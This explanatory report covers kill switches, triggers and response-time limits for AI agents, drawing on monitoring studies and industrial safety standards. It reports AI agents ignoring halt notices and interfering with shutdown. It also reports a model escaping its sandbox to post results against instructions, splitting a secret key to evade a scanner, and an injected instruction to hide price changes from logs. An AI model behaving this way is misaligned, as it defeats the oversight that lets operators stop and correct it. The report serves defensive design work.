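# Response-time limits and named owners for automatic shutdown triggers on AI agents

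## How an AI agent is stopped

An AI agent combines an AI model with software that lets it act through tools, accounts and files. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can issue a customer's refund, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to get one. Businesses use agents to write and run code, answer customers, move money and manage servers, often faster than a person can follow.

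Organisations that run agents write rules for stopping them when a certain condition is met. For example, if an agent spends more than a set sum in an hour, the software cuts it off, or a particular member of staff gets an alert and has ten minutes to decide whether to do so. The condition is the trigger, and any measure that ends or suspends the agent's ability to act is a stop. Journalists and legislators tend to call the whole arrangement a kill switch, after the red button on a factory machine. The comparison is loose because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out, strong AI systems run across many computers and cannot be shut down by pulling a single plug.

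### Where the model ends and the software begins

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in the agent except the model. The model and the harness work in a loop, described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the task needs a tool, the model replies with a structured request that names the tool and gives the values to use with it. The program, never the model, runs the operation and sends back the result. The model then replies with another request or a final answer.

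*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses one symbol for the model's output at a given step and another for the action the harness then executes. The harness checks permissions and budgets between the output and the action.

An AI agent can be stopped because the model only requests actions and separate software carries them out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, gives the example of an email. The model requests that the email be sent, and a program that controls the mail account sends it. That program is ordinary software, so measures such as revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it, whatever the model produces.

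Some tools run on the model company's machines. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and some code itself, and one request from a customer's program can trigger several of these operations before a reply comes back. The customer's program is not involved in these steps, so a stop in that program can take effect only before it sends the request or after it receives the reply.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents stop when told to. Agents that received a halt notice in the middle of a task complied in 23% of trials. When a small piece of code in the harness watched for the same notice and ended the loop on seeing it, the agents stopped in all 120 trials. Failure to notice the request explains only part of the gap. In a separate experiment with two models, the halt notice appeared in the conversation itself, and in all 20 runs the agent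 acknowledged it but finished its task anyway. The models were older ones and newer models may comply more often, so the 23% is a poor guide to current behavior. The harness result should hold up better, because the code ends the loop regardless of what the model does.

Perez recounts controlled tests in which some models also interfered with attempts to stop them. Engineers therefore put the stop mechanism outside the agent. Munirathinam's code was outside the model but inside the harness. The trade publication TechTarget goes further and recommends a separate control system that the agent cannot override or disable.

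### Enforcement points and what each leaves running

An enforcement point is a place outside the agent where a stop takes effect. Different organisations control different enforcement points, and Perez finds that a stop at any one of them leaves part of the activity running. The table builds on Perez's map of these points and has separate rows for credentials and the network link. The "deployer" is the organisation that puts the agent into use.

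| Enforcement point | Effect of a stop there | What may keep running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Other systems refuse the agent's next request | The agent itself, and any order those systems have already accepted | The deployer, or the service that issued the keys |
| Tool access | The agent loses one tool or all of them | The agent's program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route | The deployer |
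| Network link | Nothing passes between the agent's machine and the outside | Work on files inside the machine, and jobs already on other computers | The deployer or a cloud company |
| Server that runs the agent's program | The program ends | The model, which still serves other programs; someone may also start the program again elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| Server that runs the model | The model produces no further output | The agent's program, with its latest tool requests already on their way | The model's provider |
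| Processors and power | The machines lose their chips or their electricity | Effects on other systems; a power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need | Chip makers, data centres, utilities |

Revoking an agent's credentials works even when nobody can find the machine it is running on, because the services it contacts will refuse them. But agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and pass credentials on to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Even a well-designed revocation takes time to spread, because a company dealing with an agent will refuse a copied credential only once it has received notice of the revocation.

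If an agent works under the login of the employee who launched it, revoking the login locks out the employee too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, with permissions for its task. Sherlock also likes credentials that expire after a set time, which end a forgotten agent's access without anybody having to act.

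The same idea exists for chips, so far mostly as a proposal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI processors that run only with a valid licence. Perez observes that such schemes reverse the usual default, so the machine stops working unless someone renews its authorisation. Nvidia already offers something narrower, a hardware design called Sentry that monitors an agent from outside the computer it runs on. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. This covers only misbehaviour that crosses a boundary, so it would not stop an agent that pays the wrong people through an account it is authorised to use.

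Stopping an agent at any enforcement point does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. Repairing the effects of those actions is separate work.

### Pause, shutdown and the milder measures

A pause keeps the agent's state (the conversation so far, the half-written file, its place in the task) so that work can continue after review. A shutdown ends the run and withdraws the agent's access. Any single enforcement point leaves something running, so a thorough shutdown uses several. For example, what TechTarget calls a hard stop cuts network connections, ends the running program and revokes the agent's keys.

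OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitoring program that follows an agent's whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company introduced the program, among other measures, after limited internal trials of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had not caught. If the alarm is false, the user lets the work continue. A mistaken pause usually does little harm beyond the delay, though any stop at a bad moment can cause damage. An organisation can therefore pause an agent on weaker evidence than it would want for a shutdown.

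Throttling is a milder measure that slows the agent down but lets it keep working. A throttle that allows a fixed number of actions in a given time is called a rate cap. An agent that is doing harm will continue to do it under a throttle, but more slowly, which gives people more time to investigate. Throttling has to be enforced, just as stopping does. When Munirathinam only asked agents to limit themselves, they showed no measurable difference from agents that had not been asked.

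Withdrawing a permission removes one of an agent's abilities and leaves the others. For example, a customer-service agent that has been issuing improper refunds might lose access to the payment tool but continue answering questions. This stops the refunds as long as the agent has no other way to issue them.

Whoever orders a stop also has to choose how much it covers. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. An order to "stop the agent" could mean halting the session, the agent or the whole account.

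### From the harmful act to the stop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. At 2 p.m., after a faulty update to the price list, the agent starts issuing £40 refunds to customers who are owed nothing, at a rate of one every five seconds. The shop's supplier has promised that its kill switch halts any agent within ten seconds. The left-hand column of the table lists the sequence of times that applies to any incident of this kind, and the other details are invented for this example.

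| Moment | In the shop | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | The first wrong refund goes out | 14:00:00 |
| Detection | A monitoring program registers an abnormal number of refunds | 14:06:00 |
| Alert | A message reaches the duty manager's phone | 14:06:30 |
| Acknowledgement by a person | The manager comes out of a meeting and confirms receipt | 14:21:00 |
| Decision | After reading through some of the refunds, the manager decides to halt the agent | 14:33:00 |
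| Stop order | The manager finds the right screen and presses the button | 14:34:50 |
| Stop in effect | The payment system refuses the agent's next refund | 14:35:00 |

The supplier has kept its promise to the second. The shop has still lost 35 minutes and about 420 refunds, or £16,800.

That loss is the exposure: the harm an agent can do between the start of bad behaviour and the moment the stop takes effect. If the agent does harm at a steady rate, the sum is simple:

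exposure = harmful actions per minute × cost of each × total minutes in the chain

In this example, the loss is 12 × £40 × 35, or £16,800. Each minute of delay costs £480 at any stage, so the longest intervals are the ones worth shortening. An instant kill switch would have saved the shop £80. If the manager had confirmed the alert within five minutes and the later steps had taken just as long, the shop would have saved £4,560.

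A company's claim that it can stop its agents in seconds may be true but cover only the last step of the process, depending on when the timing starts. OpenAI gives a figure of 35 seconds for Control Room, its system for halting research jobs, but measures it from when the system receives the instruction to stop, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

The chain is shorter with what TechTarget calls a circuit breaker, software that watches a quantity such as spending and halts the agent when the figure passes a limit. Nobody has to acknowledge or decide anything. Detection still takes time, and in the shop detection alone took six minutes and cost £2,880.

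### The five parts of a rule

The shop had a monitor, a manager and a working switch. It had no rule to connect them. A complete one has five parts: a trigger, a time limit, an owner, a stop and a restart. For the shop it might run like this:

If the agent issues more than 20 refunds in any ten minutes, the payments duty manager receives an alert and then has five minutes to decide whether the agent may continue. If the manager does not decide in that time, the agent stops. The stop revokes the agent's refund credential and pauses its open conversations. Only the head of payments may restore the credential, and only after someone has found the cause and listed the wrong refunds.

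The trigger is a count, so a machine can check it and nobody has to argue about whether it has fired. The response-time limit is the longest time the rule allows between two named points, here the alert and the decision. The rule names both points because "within five minutes" could otherwise refer to any part of the process. The limit also has a default on expiry, which is what happens if time runs out before anyone decides. In this rule, the agent stops. A rule could instead let the agent continue, but it would then offer much less protection when the manager is unavailable.

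The owner is a named person or staffed role with the duty and the power to act on the trigger. A duty manager who has to ask the IT department for access to the switch lacks that power. The fourth part identifies the kind of stop and its enforcement point, in this case a withdrawn credential and a pause. The fifth states who may restart the agent, and on what evidence.

On the same afternoon, this rule would have fired at the twenty-first refund, 100 seconds in. Suppose the alert goes out at once, the manager never sees it, and the stop order follows automatically when the limit expires. With a five-minute limit and the same ten-second switch, the agent stops 6 minutes 50 seconds in, at a cost of about £3,280.

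Perez divides the subject differently, into what it is possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. Perez treats speed as one aspect of what is possible. Speed deserves its own category for agents, because the same trigger and the same owner can lead to a loss of a few hundred pounds or many thousands, depending on the response time allowed. Restart also needs its own category, and lawmakers have largely overlooked it. None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it and when operation may resume.

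## What sets off a stop

The online shop's rule fires when the agent issues more than 20 refunds in any ten minutes. A trigger like this specifies a quantity (refunds issued), a threshold (20), a period (any ten minutes), a scope (one agent) and a response (alert the duty manager and start a five-minute limit). A small change to any of these can determine whether the rule catches a fault.

### Writing the condition

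Software outside the agent has to record the quantity that triggers a stop. If the limit is on payments, the software has to check it before each payment, because a later check could not refuse a single payment larger than the whole allowance. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, includes tests of spending limits that software checks after each call to the model. On average, agents overshot by the price of the call that crossed the limit, which is trivial when calls cost pennies.

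If the shop counted refunds in separate ten-minute blocks, the agent could issue 20 at the end of one block and 20 at the start of the next without triggering the rule. A rolling ten-minute count prevents this but still misses slow losses. An agent that issues exactly 20 wrong refunds every ten minutes never exceeds the threshold, and at £40 each it gives away £115,200 in a day. The shop could add a daily limit to catch this.

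A limit's scope decides whose actions count towards the total. Ten agents that each issue 15 refunds in ten minutes can stay within a per-agent limit, though together they issue 150. Treating the flag rate for single actions as the rate for whole runs causes too many stops. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of information leaks, set to flag about 5% of individual calls. Because a run contains many calls, 59% of runs had at least one flag, and a rule that halted runs at the first flag would have stopped all of these.

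The response can become more severe as the measured quantity rises. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of a spending limit, a throttle at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent used about $15 of model time before anyone noticed.

### Countable and judged triggers

Software can check a countable trigger, such as total spending, consecutive errors or access to a forbidden file, without interpreting anything. A judged trigger depends on an assessment, usually by a second AI model that reads a record of the agent's actions and estimates whether the agent is exceeding its task. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a manual for users of the company's kill switch, describes detectors for leaks of personal data and for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the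 agent reads. Customers can also describe other misbehaviour in their own words.

Triggers based on counts miss harms that nobody thought to count. A limit on the number of refunds does not stop a single refund of £50,000. Simple patterns also match harmless actions that resemble harmful ones. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail with 847 pattern rules on runs by coding agents. The guardrail flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent went beyond its task, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, and their timing was no better than chance. Among the runs they flagged, detectors that assess meaning raised the alarm within three steps of the first violation about four times as often as the guardrail did. AI models generated the runs from patterns in real incidents, so the records are tidier than those of a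 working business.

Judged triggers tend to miss harmful actions that look authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they go ahead. The model let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent's own explanations could also mislead the checking model, so Anthropic removes them from the record the model receives.

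Anthropic adds a trigger based on a count to the one based on judgment. The checking model blocks one action at a time, and the agent then looks for another way to do its task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the user. If no user is present, it ends the program. A single block is weak evidence that an agent needs stopping, but repeated blocks suggest that it keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

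### ServiceNow's three-day rule

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. Its customers can set an agent to start automatically whenever a record, such as a support ticket, meets some condition. If someone writes the condition badly, the agent may start on the same ticket again and again, and the customer pays for every run. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) gives a complete rule for this fault. (ServiceNow also calls the starting condition a "trigger", although it starts an agent and the kill switch stops one.)

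| Part of the rule | ServiceNow's default |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Times that one starting condition launches an agent on the same record |
| Threshold | Five launches per record, on at least 25 different records |
| Period | 24 hours, repeated on three consecutive days |
| Scope | One starting condition |
| Response | A warning email each day; on the third day, in "enforce" mode only, the software disables the starting condition |

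A program checks the counts once a day. The emails go to the person who created the starting condition and to the creators of any agents attached to it. By default, ServiceNow's software sends a warning every day and never disables anything. Customers have to choose "enforce" mode if they want it to disable conditions. If someone turns a disabled condition back on, the count returns to day one, so an unrepaired fault gets another three days before the software disables the condition again.

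At least 375 runs (25 records, five launches, three days) take place before the cut-off, and the rule sets no maximum. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee who has written a guide to these settings, says a run with up to four tools costs 25 "assists", the company's billing unit, and a run with nine to 20 tools costs 150. Before the cut-off, the customer pays for at least 9,375 assists if each run uses up to four tools, or 56,250 if each uses nine to 20.

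A three-day wait is tolerable when the harm is an inflated bill. The same rule would not have helped the online shop, because each wrong refund went to a different customer, so no record would have reached five launches. The rule also would not fire on an agent that starts four times a day on each of 10,000 tickets, or 40,000 times a day in total.

ServiceNow has faster limits for some of these cases. Chen explains that, by default, the software allows no more than 50 runs that create records in 15 minutes, and no more than five that update the same record. It also checks usage every three hours and sends an alert if usage has risen by half and reached 5,000 assists. Legitimate work can also trigger these limits. Another ServiceNow guide warns that some customers create loops on purpose when they process records in batches.

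ServiceNow's kill switch, demonstrated on stage, worked differently (Fortune, 2026). A simulated alert showed that an agent had received a hidden instruction to set shipping prices to $1 and keep the change out of the logs. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions. The demonstration relied on a detector that could recognise a malicious instruction and a person ready to act. The three-day rule needs neither, but it can only detect repetition.

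### Monitors that follow a whole run

A trigger based on counting repeated launches would have missed the failures that OpenAI described in July 2026. The company had told a long-running model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, the model tried to reach other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a digital key. The model split the key into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete key never appeared in one place.

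That scanner was a countable trigger, since a forbidden string is either present or absent. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so its session monitor checks the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though it did not always misbehave in the same way in the replay. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gave no percentages. It judged all the misses to be of low severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI also called the first version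 deliberately conservative and said it was still tuning the monitor to interrupt less, but did not say how many of the pauses had been mistaken.

OpenAI's monitor looks for misbehaviour that has already begun. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict misbehaviour, because pausing an agent does not undo an email it has already sent. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent reaches "violated" if, for example, it accesses sensitive data and then sends something over the network that it cannot take back.

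Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often an agent at each level moves to each of the others in a single step. Their model is a Markov chain, which assumes that the chance of moving to a given level depends only on the current one. Applying the one-step chances repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within any number of steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. The monitor intervenes when the chance passes a threshold for that type of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the threshold as a policy decision and would set it lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

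In a test on 72 further runs, 38 ended in a violation. The monitor flagged 36 of these (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. With only 34 safe runs, the monitor's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

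All the tasks were simulations. The monitor tracks which tools an agent has used but not what it sent, so an agent that carefully removed every customer's name before emailing a summary could still count as a violator. This may be partly why all 100 communication runs in the full data set counted as violations, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs. Only six of the 157 runs in the other two categories did. A much cruder rule that flagged every communication or data-handling run from the start would have caught 96.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the safe runs. The monitor's scores are almost the same, so most of its accuracy may come from distinguishing between types of task.

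### When harmful actions are rare

More than half of the test runs in *SafetyDrift* contained a violation. Harmful actions should be far rarer in ordinary use, so a detector's alarms would be much less likely to be correct there.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 10 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. The general formula is:

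share of alarms that are true = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

where the true alarms are the harmful actions multiplied by the detection rate, and the false alarms are the harmless actions multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. The false alarms dominate because there are 99,999 harmless actions for every harmful one.

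Suppose every alarm goes to a second check that removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 9 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half are true. But the second check also causes the company to miss about six harmful actions every ten days instead of one.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector of the time could keep false alarms that low and still catch most intrusions.

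Recent tests on agents have found the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied a detector that compared hijacked runs with harmless ones and rated the hijacked run as more suspicious in 88% of pairs. When 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that at least 97% of a detector's alarms were correct on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. It calculates that, at one setting, 25% of the detector's alarms would be true if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. By the same arithmetic, about one in 13 of the *SafetyDrift* monitor's flags would be true if 1% of runs contained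 a violation.

The second check in the example is better than the one Anthropic measured in Claude Code. Claude Code's checking model first makes a quick decision, then reconsiders each flagged action more carefully. The second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, which removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, so it kept about 89% of the true alarms. A second check of that quality would leave the company with about 9 true alarms and 47 false ones a day. A further check of the same kind might help less, since two models that read the same record are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

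### Which triggers may act alone

Letting a trigger stop an agent on its own makes sense if it prevents more harm than its false stops cause. With the first detector alone, the company would have about 100 false stops for each harmful action caught, so automatic stops would be worthwhile only if a harmful action did more than 100 times as much harm as a false stop. After the second check, the ratio is about one to one, which makes an automatic stop much easier to justify.

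Countable triggers are often reliable enough to stop an agent without a person checking first, provided that the agent has no legitimate reason to set them off. If an agent that answers customers' questions opens the payroll database, the alarm is very unlikely to be false. The same is true of a spending limit set well above normal use. A limit that ordinary work sometimes exceeds, such as ServiceNow's limit on repeated updates, needs an exception for batch jobs or a person to check the alarm.

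A trigger that relies on judgment should usually alert a person, unless the automatic response would cause little disruption. MuleSoft's detectors only flag an agent, and someone must review the flag and decide whether the software should cut off the agent's access to the model. The drawback is that an agent flagged at midnight keeps working until someone opens the review queue. OpenAI's monitor avoids this by pausing the agent before anyone reviews the alarm.

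Anthropic lets its checking model act alone because the model blocks only a single action. After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. If every mistake ended the session, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be too high for long tasks. Assuming mistakes are independent of each other, an agent that had 200 harmless actions checked would have a 55% chance of a false stop.

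### Alarm fatigue

The usual objection to thresholds is that they produce more alarms than people can take seriously. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out that someone still has to review whatever an automated monitor flags. Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout. Axelsson expected that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate.

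An experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports the objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research company had the testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. One request in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code, so people may do better at work. The decline over a session is still what one would expect from fatigue.

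An organisation can choose how many alarms reach its staff. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold according to the number of alarms a team can handle. In the example of 1,000,000 actions, if each alarm takes five minutes to review, the detector alone creates 84 hours of work a day, enough for ten or eleven full-time staff. The second check cuts this to about an hour and 40 minutes.

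Raising the threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from current agent monitors concerned safe runs, on test data where unsafe runs were common. The monitors gave true and false alarms similar scores, so a higher threshold would have discarded true alarms along with false ones. A second check that weighs more evidence can separate them better. Grouping repeated alerts also helps. By default, MuleSoft's software waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and the same kind of problem, though a second leak within that hour may go unreported.

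People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent submits. Some of that difference must come from taste, since a user can dislike a perfectly safe plan. Still, it suggests that people can review an agent's work critically when each decision covers something substantial, and that a company should save reviewers' attention for those decisions.

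## How long a response may take

Reviewing an alarm properly takes time, and the agent keeps working during the review unless something has already paused it. A response-time limit caps that delay, but the same number of minutes can allow very different amounts of harm, depending on when the clock starts, when it stops, and what happens by default if time runs out.

### What "30 minutes" can mean

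In an invented example, a retailer's agent develops a fault and pays out 20 wrong refunds a minute at $50 each, or $1,000 a minute. A monitoring program takes two minutes to detect the fault and send an alert, and the duty manager takes another three to acknowledge it. The retailer's policy is to stop a faulty agent "within 30 minutes".

| Where the 30 minutes start | Latest stop, counted from the first wrong refund | Loss by then |
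|---|---|---|
| First wrong refund | 30 minutes | $30,000 |
| Alert | 32 minutes | $32,000 |
| Manager's acknowledgement | 35 minutes | $35,000 |

The starting point changes the loss by only $5,000 here, but it matters much more when a stage is delayed or fails. If the monitor takes two hours to detect the fault, a limit that starts at the alert lets the agent run for 150 minutes and lose $150,000. If the manager is asleep and never acknowledges the alert, a limit that starts at acknowledgement never begins, so it never expires.

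Counting from the first wrong refund would avoid both problems, but a timer can't start at a moment that nobody has noticed. The timer that runs during the incident has to start at an event the software can record as it happens, usually the sending of the alert. A limit counted from the first wrong refund is still useful as a design target. The retailer can choose a monitor, a staff rota and a switch that should together take less than 30 minutes, and can check the logs after an incident to see whether they did.

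An alert can also fail to arrive. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes how a failed level sensor at the Buncefield oil depot in England kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator. An independent switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed, leading to an explosion. A timer that starts at the alert therefore needs a separate check that the monitor is working.

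Nuclear regulators also differ on when to start counting. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, counts 30 minutes from the event that sets off a fault. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts them from the moment the operator can see that the plant needs a safety system. The two moments nearly coincide in many reactor faults, according to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors. An AI agent's fault may begin hours before the operator can see that the agent needs to be shut down.

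The end point needs the same care, since "respond" could mean acknowledging the alert, making a decision, giving the order or putting the stop into effect. OpenAI's 35-second figure covers only the time after the stop order, while the five-second limit in European rules on automated trading covers only the alert. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communications, avoids these gaps with a definition that covers the longest time from when a sensor reacts to when the machine reaches its safe state, even if errors or failures occur on the way. The retailer could likewise allow at most 15 minutes from when the alert is sent to the payment system's first refusal, whether or not the manager answers.

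A rule should also state whether a second alert restarts the time limit. If it does, an agent that sets off a new alert every four minutes could keep a five-minute limit from ever expiring. ONR does not require a new 30-minute period each time new information arrives.

### The exposure formula

The formula used for the online shop also gives the retailer's exposure:

exposure = actions per minute × harm per action × total minutes to stop

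The response time is the sum of four stages. Suppose the retailer's manager needs ten minutes to decide and the switch takes half a minute to work.

| Stage | Minutes | Loss during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | $2,000 |
| Acknowledgement | 3 | $3,000 |
| Decision | 10 | $10,000 |
| Enforcement | 0.5 | $500 |
| Total | 15.5 | $15,500 |

Without the two human steps, the agent stops after 2.5 minutes and the loss is $2,500.

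The same formula, turned round, gives a time budget:

longest tolerable time = tolerable loss ÷ (actions per minute × harm per action)

If the retailer can tolerate a loss of only $1,000, it has one minute to detect the fault and stop the agent. Detection alone takes two minutes, so neither a manager nor an automatic stop that depends on the same monitor could act in time. The retailer would have to detect the fault within 30 seconds, check each refund before paying it, or slow the agent down. Capping the agent at eight refunds a minute would hold the loss to $1,000 with an automatic stop, provided that the monitor still detected the fault within two minutes, which is harder when there are fewer wrong refunds to detect. Perez describes the same constraint on railways. No rule can shorten the time a train physically needs to brake, so regulators set speed limits and minimum distances between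 trains.

If the rate of harm changes during the incident, someone has to add up the losses minute by minute. The formula's accuracy also depends on the times used, and typical times are the wrong ones for setting a limit. The retailer's manager may usually need 13 minutes in all, but the losses will be greatest when the manager needs an hour.

### Process safety time

Chemical plant engineers call the time budget "process safety time". IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in refineries, chemical works and similar plants, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that will follow if the safety system does nothing. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) notes that this period is a property of the process only, so quicker operators do not lengthen it. The safety system has to detect the failure and finish its work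 within that period, with an allowance for lag, because a vessel takes time to cool. Agents have lags too, for example when payments are already queued when someone revokes the credential.

The end point in this definition is disputed. In IEC 61508, a related standard quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, the period ends when the protective action must be complete, which may be some time before the accident. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee says the concept is confusing and often misused, and that the committee is seriously discussing it while revising the standard.

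The names for parts of the period can also mislead. EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes a widely used guide to alarms, EEMUA 191. EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time* is the time between a condition becoming abnormal and the start of the alarm, so it measures the equipment's speed. Its *Operator Response Time* is the time from the alarm to the moment when someone must act. A supplier who promises a "response time" of ten seconds could mean either.

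Akintoye and Harrow, engineers at a company that designs process plants, estimate the time from the alarm onwards:

process safety time = (value at the accident − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

One of Akintoye and Harrow's examples is a gas compressor that normally runs at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C, so the time available is the time the gas takes to heat up by those 40 degrees. Heating may speed up or slow down as a fault develops, so they check each estimate against a simulation of the plant.

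The retailer can do the same calculation with money. If it can tolerate a loss of $1,000 and the alarm goes off at $200, it will lose the remaining $800 in 48 seconds. Lowering the alarm to $100 would add six seconds but cause more false alarms. The retailer chooses its own tolerable loss, whereas the compressor's limit depends on how the manufacturer built it. The retailer could therefore be tempted to choose a high figure so that its manager appears to have enough time.

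### The least time an operator needs

Process safety time is the maximum time a response may take. Rules for reactors and plants also set a minimum time that a design must leave for a person to respond before its engineers may count on that person to prevent an accident. Engineers call relying on a person in this way "giving the operator credit". If a fault develops too fast to leave that much time, an automatic system has to deal with it.

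Readers can easily mistake a minimum response time for a maximum. An industry group wrote that a manual step at a reactor could be expected "within 30-minutes or so". Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2008) asked in the margin what event the 30 minutes started from, and whether this was the minimum time the operator must have or the maximum before the plant lost its safety margin.

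Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects safety systems to start automatically and work without human help for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a study of how long operators need. Its reasoning is that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. If analysis shows that operators need longer than 30 minutes, the longer time applies. ONR quotes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that gives, as examples, 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

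The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 has a more detailed scheme. In its 1994 edition, the minimum time depends on how rare the fault is and on *n*, the number of separate manipulations (such as opening a valve) that the action takes. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the figures.

| Expected frequency of the fault at one reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Minimum total for one manipulation |
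|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 + *n* minutes | 7 minutes |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + *n* minutes | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 + *n* minutes | 26 minutes |

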